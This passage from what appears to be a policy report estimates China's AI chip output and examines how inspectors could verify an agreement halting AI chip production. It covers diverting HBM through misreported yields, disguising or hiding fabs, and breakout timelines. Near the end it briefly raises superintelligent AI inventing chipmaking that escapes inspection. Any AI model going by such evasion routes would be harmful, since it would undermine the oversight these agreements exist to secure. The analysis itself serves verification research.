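Feith also says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027, a forecast from CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Epoch AI expects about the same. This gap is widening because Nvidia is improving so fast. But if an agreement froze chip development and capped production, Nvidia would stop pulling ahead, and the important figure would be the number of chips China could make. Huawei made about 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and should make nearly twice as many in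 2026. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, even though Huawei's share of computing power would stay at around 1 percent if it used only Chinese HBM.

Huawei's own plans are more ambitious. The Ascend 960 is due in 2027 and the 970 in 2028, each with twice the computing power of its predecessor, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). In September 2026 Huawei brought the training version of the 960 forward by three quarters. These are a vendor's promises, and Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that some of the numbers aren't yet backed by a datasheet and that Huawei admitted it can't meet demand. Huawei had recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, blaming scarce components. A faster design also doesn't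 increase the supply of HBM. Epoch AI expects most of the promised improvement to come from putting more silicon in each package, because the 960 uses the same N+3 process as the 950 and N+4 adds only about 20 percent to density.

SMIC's financial results are weaker evidence of AI chip capacity than they look. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes observers who call China's move to domestic chips irreversible. But the AI-related demand that SMIC's co-chief executive describes in the article is for power, specialty memory and controller chips, none of which can train a model. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026), which covers the first half of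 the year, similarly concludes that Chinese foundries are making good money from older processes but haven't closed the gap in lithography or at the leading edge.

Some critics of export controls say the controls push China towards self-sufficiency. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable controls, and that its drive for self-reliance is much older than the chip rules. The observers in the Global Times unintentionally support him, since they expect the trend to continue whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. However, according to Patel and colleagues, Huawei went from buying almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 to being the world's fourth-largest buyer in 2024, when it spent $7.3 billion. The controls almost certainly contributed to that increase. They have probably reduced the number of chips China can make now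 while giving it more reason to build a supply chain that a later embargo couldn't cut. An agreement signed in 2027 would benefit from the lower output, but if it had to last until 2040, it would also have to cope with China's stronger incentive to build that supply chain.

### What inspectors would do in a fab

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of logic and HBM production from the fab through testing, packaging and assembly, until the finished chips reached a declared data centre. Inspectors could compare the counts at each stage. If 600,000 working dies left the fab and only 500,000 reached the packaging line, someone would have to account for the other 100,000.

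Low yields make diversion harder to detect. To get 167,000 good HBM stacks a month at a yield of 25 percent, CXMT would have to start making about 667,000. If it reported a yield of 20 percent, it could divert 33,000 good stacks a month as supposed rejects, enough for about 3,300 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would therefore have to count the rejects too, test a sample and watch workers destroy them.

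The draft lists tamper-proof cameras among the ways to monitor data centres but leaves the methods for fabs to an annex. Cameras would also suit a fab, particularly where wafers, dies and stacks change hands. The INF treaty of 1987 let inspectors outside a former missile plant weigh or x-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile, but that wouldn't work for a fab because a processor die is about the size of a postage stamp. Inspectors also couldn't use HBM to identify AI chips, as half of Huawei's 2026 output probably has none. They would have to look for the circuits that multiply matrices, which the draft also mentions.

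The draft would halt AI chip production wherever inspectors can't track it, which could affect China more than Taiwan. Huawei is building its own fabs, which could eventually make more than SMIC's comparable lines, according to Tom's Hardware. Feith refers to dozens of fabs that reportedly produce restricted chips for Huawei. Any of these fabs that Beijing wouldn't open to inspectors would have to stop making AI chips.

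Halting AI chip production wouldn't remove the ability to make the chips, though. The draft would also allow an annual cap on AI chip production to limit breakout, but a fab held to a tenth of its capacity could still make the rest. The same machines could keep producing phone processors, which the agreement permits, so the staff would stay in practice and the equipment in good order. A halt would still delay breakout, because at SMIC's current pace the first new AI chips would appear about eight months after the state restarted production. If the lines had been making AI chips under inspection, they would turn out finished ones in the first week.

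### The first year of an open breakout

The table below gives a year of China's AI chip output at 2026 rates, assuming it has expelled the inspectors, used up its old stock of foreign memory and can't get more. The last column also assumes that the agreement had halted AI chip production, which leaves only four months of output in the first year.

| What China makes | H100-equivalents, lines already running | H100-equivalents, lines halted |
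|---|---|---|
| Chips with Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | 40,000 |
| Those chips plus 950PRs at the 2026 rate | 500,000 | 165,000 |
| 950PRs with all of SMIC's AI chip capacity | 1.3 million | 430,000 |

The middle row is the most realistic for late 2026, though three-quarters of its computing power comes from 950PRs. The bottom row depends on TMTPost's figure of 2.6 million chips and would require every wafer that SMIC now gives Cambricon and the others. CXMT's conversion plan could raise the top row to about 1.1 million, but only if CXMT finished the conversion before the breakout and the packaging lines could keep up.

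Because these chips would arrive gradually, even 500,000 of them would do only about half as much computation in the first year as a hidden stock of the same size. They would add a little over a quarter to the estimated 1.8 million H100-equivalents that China already had at the end of 2025.

The embargo would begin at once. Feith says China still relies on Dutch and Japanese companies for chipmaking tools, components, servicing and support. Patel and colleagues say it also depends on vacuum chambers and valves from Switzerland, Japanese equipment for the vertical connections in HBM, and network switches and data-centre processors that they believe Huawei gets from TSMC through shell companies. SMIC would have to make the switches and processors itself or run down a stockpile.

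None of this would stop production in the first week. SMIC and CXMT have stockpiled equipment, and a machine without a service contract usually deteriorates gradually. If a tenth of the remaining machines failed every three months, a fab would still have about two-thirds of them after a year. SMIC could lose a third of its capacity and still make far more dies than China has HBM for. CXMT has no spare capacity, so every HBM line that stops reduces the number of training chips China can finish. An embargo would therefore do the most damage in the first year if it concentrated on parts and servicing for the memory factories.

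## How long would a new fab take, in the open or in secret?

A government that expects a long contest will want to build more fabs. A memory fab would be the most useful addition for China, because SMIC can already produce far more processor dies than China has HBM to supply. The available statistics on construction times cover both memory and logic fabs.

### Construction times

In *No Permits, No Fabs*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), VerWey (2021) timed about 635 fabs that chipmakers built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The fabs took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea (620), Taiwan (654), China (701) and the Americas (736).

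Fabs in the United States took an average of 665 days to build in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, while the number of projects fell from 55 to 22. China's average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, when it built 95 fabs. Taiwan's rose from 610 days to 703 and then fell to 642. China also built 32 fabs that can each start at least 100,000 wafers a month, in an average of 655 days. But foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own most of China's large advanced fabs, so China's speed partly reflects their experience rather than that of SMIC or CXMT.

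Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs, gives averages of 19 months for Taiwan and 38 for the United States. Both figures include permits and design, which VerWey's excludes. The Taiwanese figure ends at handover, according to Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, while the American one runs until the fab can start making wafers, according to Semiconductor Digest. The real gap between the two countries is therefore probably smaller than 19 months. VerWey's 918 days is about 30 months, so permits and design could account for the other eight months in Exyte's US figure. A government in a hurry could waive the permits, but engineers would still have to design the fab.

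### What the construction clock leaves out

These times are a minimum for a defecting state. They cover fabs for old and simple chips, and most of the builders could order whatever machines they needed. An Exyte executive told an industry conference that a large modern fab costs more than $20 billion, of which the building accounts for $4 billion to $6 billion. Most of the rest pays for about 2,000 machines, many of which an embargo would cut off. VerWey's times also end when production begins, before the fab has raised its yield, and they exclude the time needed to develop a process or secure HBM and packaging.

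TSMC's first fab in Arizona took about three and a half years to go from the start of construction in April 2021 to volume production in the last quarter of 2024, even though TSMC was copying a process it already ran in Taiwan, could buy any machine it wanted, and had the US government's support. It still had to send the first wafers to Taiwan for advanced packaging. TechSpot attributes TSMC's problems partly to its inexperience in the United States and partly to a wider gap in building efficiency. China would probably construct the building faster, but it would have much more trouble equipping it.

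The one exception to the floor is adding a hall to an existing fab. VerWey counted only new sites, and an existing fab already has the power, water and trained staff. Expanding SMIC's or CXMT's plants would be the obvious first move in an open breakout.

### Can China make its own chipmaking machines?

Chinese toolmakers are strongest outside lithography. Naura sells machines for etching, depositing films and cleaning wafers, while AMEC specialises in etching. Bresnick (2026) writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Beijing has told Chinese fabs to buy half of their tools domestically, but that China still depends on foreign companies for advanced lithography.

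SMEE, in Shanghai, is China's oldest lithography company. Its engineers and those of a newer company, Yuliangsheng, now contribute to Aishengna, a state-owned company. In July 2026, Aishengna began producing immersion DUV machines, the kind SMIC uses for its 7 nm chips, according to Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. The plan was to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

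Twenty immersion lithography machines could be enough for a useful fab. Suppose each wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, and a Chinese machine does 50 exposures an hour, a fraction of what ASML's best can do, for 600 hours a month. Each machine could then handle 750 wafers a month, and 20 machines could handle 15,000, which is reportedly how many Huawei gets from SMIC.

The harder problem is whether the machines work well enough to align dozens of exposures on each wafer, for thousands of wafers, without breaking down. Potkin's source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean specialist in EUV, says China announced a lithography machine with the same type of light source a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

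The machines may not be fully Chinese either. According to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting, Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If Aishengna's machines use the same lenses, an embargo would limit China to the lenses it had already obtained.

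Export controls have slowed this effort but not stopped it. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, but China still provided about 16 percent of its sales in the first half of 2026. In mid-2025, ASML and Tokyo Electron were still servicing machines that SMIC used for advanced chips, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. The effect of the controls on output is hard to measure because Huawei was also using dies from TSMC. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production ranged from 200,000 Ascends, the US government's internal estimate, to 700,000 or more when chips made with TSMC dies are included. The effect on breakout is clearer, since the more DUV machines China buys now, the fewer it will have to make later.

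### China's EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a team including former ASML engineers had finished building an EUV prototype in early 2025, in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. It produced EUV light but no working chips, and it was far larger than ASML's machines, which are about the size of a school bus. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

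The optics are the main weakness, because the team has struggled to get mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. It has also relied on parts from old ASML machines and on restricted components from Nikon and Canon. These sources may be enough for one prototype, but a fab needs several machines and a steady supply of spares.

The public evidence since then suggests slow progress. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China is developing its own EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). That month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source (Li, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, 2026). ASML's production machines use sources of roughly 250 to 500 watts. The start-up says it could sell its source in three to five years, but experts doubt that China can develop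 a viable EUV machine within a decade (Jo, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, 2026). They suspect that China publicises such prototypes partly to attract funding and to argue that export controls are pointless.

These doubts may not apply fully to the Shenzhen machine, which is a separate and secret project. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019, but it had to find out whether EUV would work at all. China knows that it does and has hired people who helped develop it. China could have a machine that can run in a fab in the early 2030s, though the late 2030s seem at least as likely.

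### Three timelines

The table estimates how long a state would need to produce its first AI chips from a new fab, counting from a decision at the end of 2026. It allows three months for design and about 22 months for construction, based on the Chinese average of 675 days. On a fast project in Singapore, Exyte moved in the first tool 12 months after sinking the first foundation pile, so the table assigns the last ten of the 22 months to installing tools. It adds a year to develop a process on unfamiliar machines. Making the wafers and packaging the chips takes another eight months with DUV, as at SMIC, or three with EUV, as at TSMC.

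| Step | Foreign DUV machines in storage | Chinese DUV machines | Chinese EUV machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining reliable lithography machines | none | 18–36 months | 66–90 months |
| Designing and building the fab | 15 months | during the wait | during the wait |
| Installing the tools | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| Developing the process | none (copied from SMIC) | 12 months | 12 months |
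| Making the first chips | 8 months | 8 months | 3 months |
| Total | 2.75 years | 4–5.5 years | 7.5–9.5 years |

The estimated waits for machines are the least certain. The DUV range is based on the assumption that Aishengna delivers its 20 machines in 2027 and needs six months to two years to make them reliable. The EUV range is based on the assumption that there are working chips by mid-2030, and that it then takes two to four years to turn a prototype into a production machine. If the experts who doubt that China can do this within a decade are right, the total is more than 12 years.

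A state could save 15 months by having an empty building ready, which it might have built legally as a fab for phone processors. If it also had foreign machines in storage, it could make its first chips in about a year and a half. With or without these preparations, the fab would need perhaps another year after its first chips to reach full output, and it would still need memory for the chips.

No state with DUV machines would wait for EUV before breaking out. EUV would matter in an agreement that had to last decades, because it would let China make much better chips and make them faster.

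### Could a state hide a fab?

Most writers on verification think a state could not build a frontier fab in secret. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that building a secret chip supply chain would be very difficult, and that whistleblower programmes and international rules may be enough to detect it. Because fewer than 20 fabs make cutting-edge AI chips, Scher and Thiergart expect that tracking these plants and key machines could prevent covert production for years. Koopmanschap and Barten rule out a covert frontier fab for now because it would have to be so large and complex.

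The numbers support them for a fab of normal size. Exyte's executive estimates that construction takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, which is 7,500 to 10,000 people each working 200 hours a month for 20 months. VerWey notes that a leading-edge fab can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes and around five million gallons of water a day. Scher and Thiergart's conversion rate puts the electricity use of 50,000 homes at about 55 megawatts, more than five times the power draw at which satellites can reliably find a data centre.

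But inspectors who find a fab still have to learn what it makes. China built more than nine new fabs a year in the 2010s, so another one wouldn't look suspicious, and a state could claim that it was for car chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) combines surveillance of construction with on-site inspections and controls on machines and materials, including silicon wafers. Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that nuclear inspectors can pick up on a cloth, but chip production has no obvious equivalent. Purchases are a better clue, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes precedents for monitoring them. The Iran deal required Iran to get approval for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. In Syria, inspectors noticed that the government said it had bought a mineral called barite to shield hospital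 radiation rooms, while the shipping papers listed its use as filtering acid.

A covert fab could also be much smaller than a commercial one. At 50 percent yield, one SMIC wafer holds enough good dies for about 20 Ascend 910Cs, or 16 H100-equivalents. A line processing only 1,000 wafers a month could therefore make 16,000 H100-equivalents a month, nearly what China could make in 2026 with its own HBM. It might need only one or two immersion machines, but it would need at least one of every other type of machine, and engineers who could get a good yield from a tiny line.

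Memory would be even harder to hide. Those 20,000 chips would need 160,000 stacks of HBM a month, almost all that forecasters expected CXMT to make in 2026. The state would have to steal the memory from monitored factories, build a secret memory fab as well, or settle for chips like the 950PR, which use slower memory that inspectors are less likely to track.

The Shenzhen project is the best real test of secrecy in this industry. Recruits worked under false names, Huawei kept its teams apart, and staff on sensitive work had limited access to their phones. Journalists still found out within a year of the prototype's completion. But by then the effort to become self-sufficient in chips had been running for six years with thousands of engineers, and outside analysts did not know it had got so far. Intelligence agencies may have known more. A secret fab would need a similar organisation plus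 a constant flow of wafers, chemicals and spare parts, so word of it would probably get out too, but perhaps not until it had been running for months.

### Older chips, diverted machines and AI engineers

A state could hide a fab more easily by using older technology. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, uses a 12 nm process that needs far less multiple patterning, and is about an eighth as fast as an H100. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s. An old fab would be enough to break the strictest proposed rule, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because 10,000 V100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would exceed it in about 23 days.

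A fab using older technology would be easier to build, but it would be a poor way to produce a large stock of chips because every later step would be harder. Matching 500,000 H100s would take four million V100s, which would draw 1,200 megawatts before cooling and need 16 million stacks of an older type of HBM. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret fabs to become feasible as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls, but such fabs would still be larger and easier to find than the hidden data centres that could use their chips.

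Inspectors can record the serial numbers of machines in declared fabs and would notice if one were missing, so diverting those machines is harder than it looks, even if it seems easier than making new ones. Machines that a state never declared are a bigger danger. ASML's records show what it sold, but they may not show where a machine went after a bank auctioned it or an intermediary bought it. Chinese-made machines leave no foreign sales record. Once Aishengna is making 20 a year, inspectors who arrive in 2029 could have to account for dozens using only Chinese paperwork. An agreement would have to provide for monitoring toolmakers as well as fabs, and starting sooner would leave fewer machines to account for.

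AI could shorten the engineering, but grinding optics and assembling machines take time however good the plans are. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an online essay whose author spent more than three years deploying AI in fabs, estimates that AI able to do all white-collar work would raise the growth rate of advanced chip production by only 20 to 30 percent over two to three years. That would mean growth of about 17 or 18 percent a year instead of 14. The author calls this estimate a guess, and it assumes no humanoid robots.

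The estimate also describes an industry that already knows how to make its machines. China has more left to learn, so AI could speed up more of its work. In the timelines above, AI could most plausibly shorten the wait for reliable machines and the year of process development. If it halved both, a state using Chinese DUV machines would need about 3.25 to 3.5 years instead of 4 to 5.5. At the lower end, it would be waiting for the building rather than the machines. Saving more time would be harder because engineers learn about a process by running wafers through it. At SMIC's pace, a complete run takes eight months, although engineers can test a few steps at a time more quickly.

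Scher and Thiergart raise the more extreme possibility that superintelligent AI could invent a way of making chips that avoids the existing supply chain. Inspecting today's chipmaking machines would not catch that. But a state would need superintelligent AI first, and by then the agreement would have failed at its main purpose.
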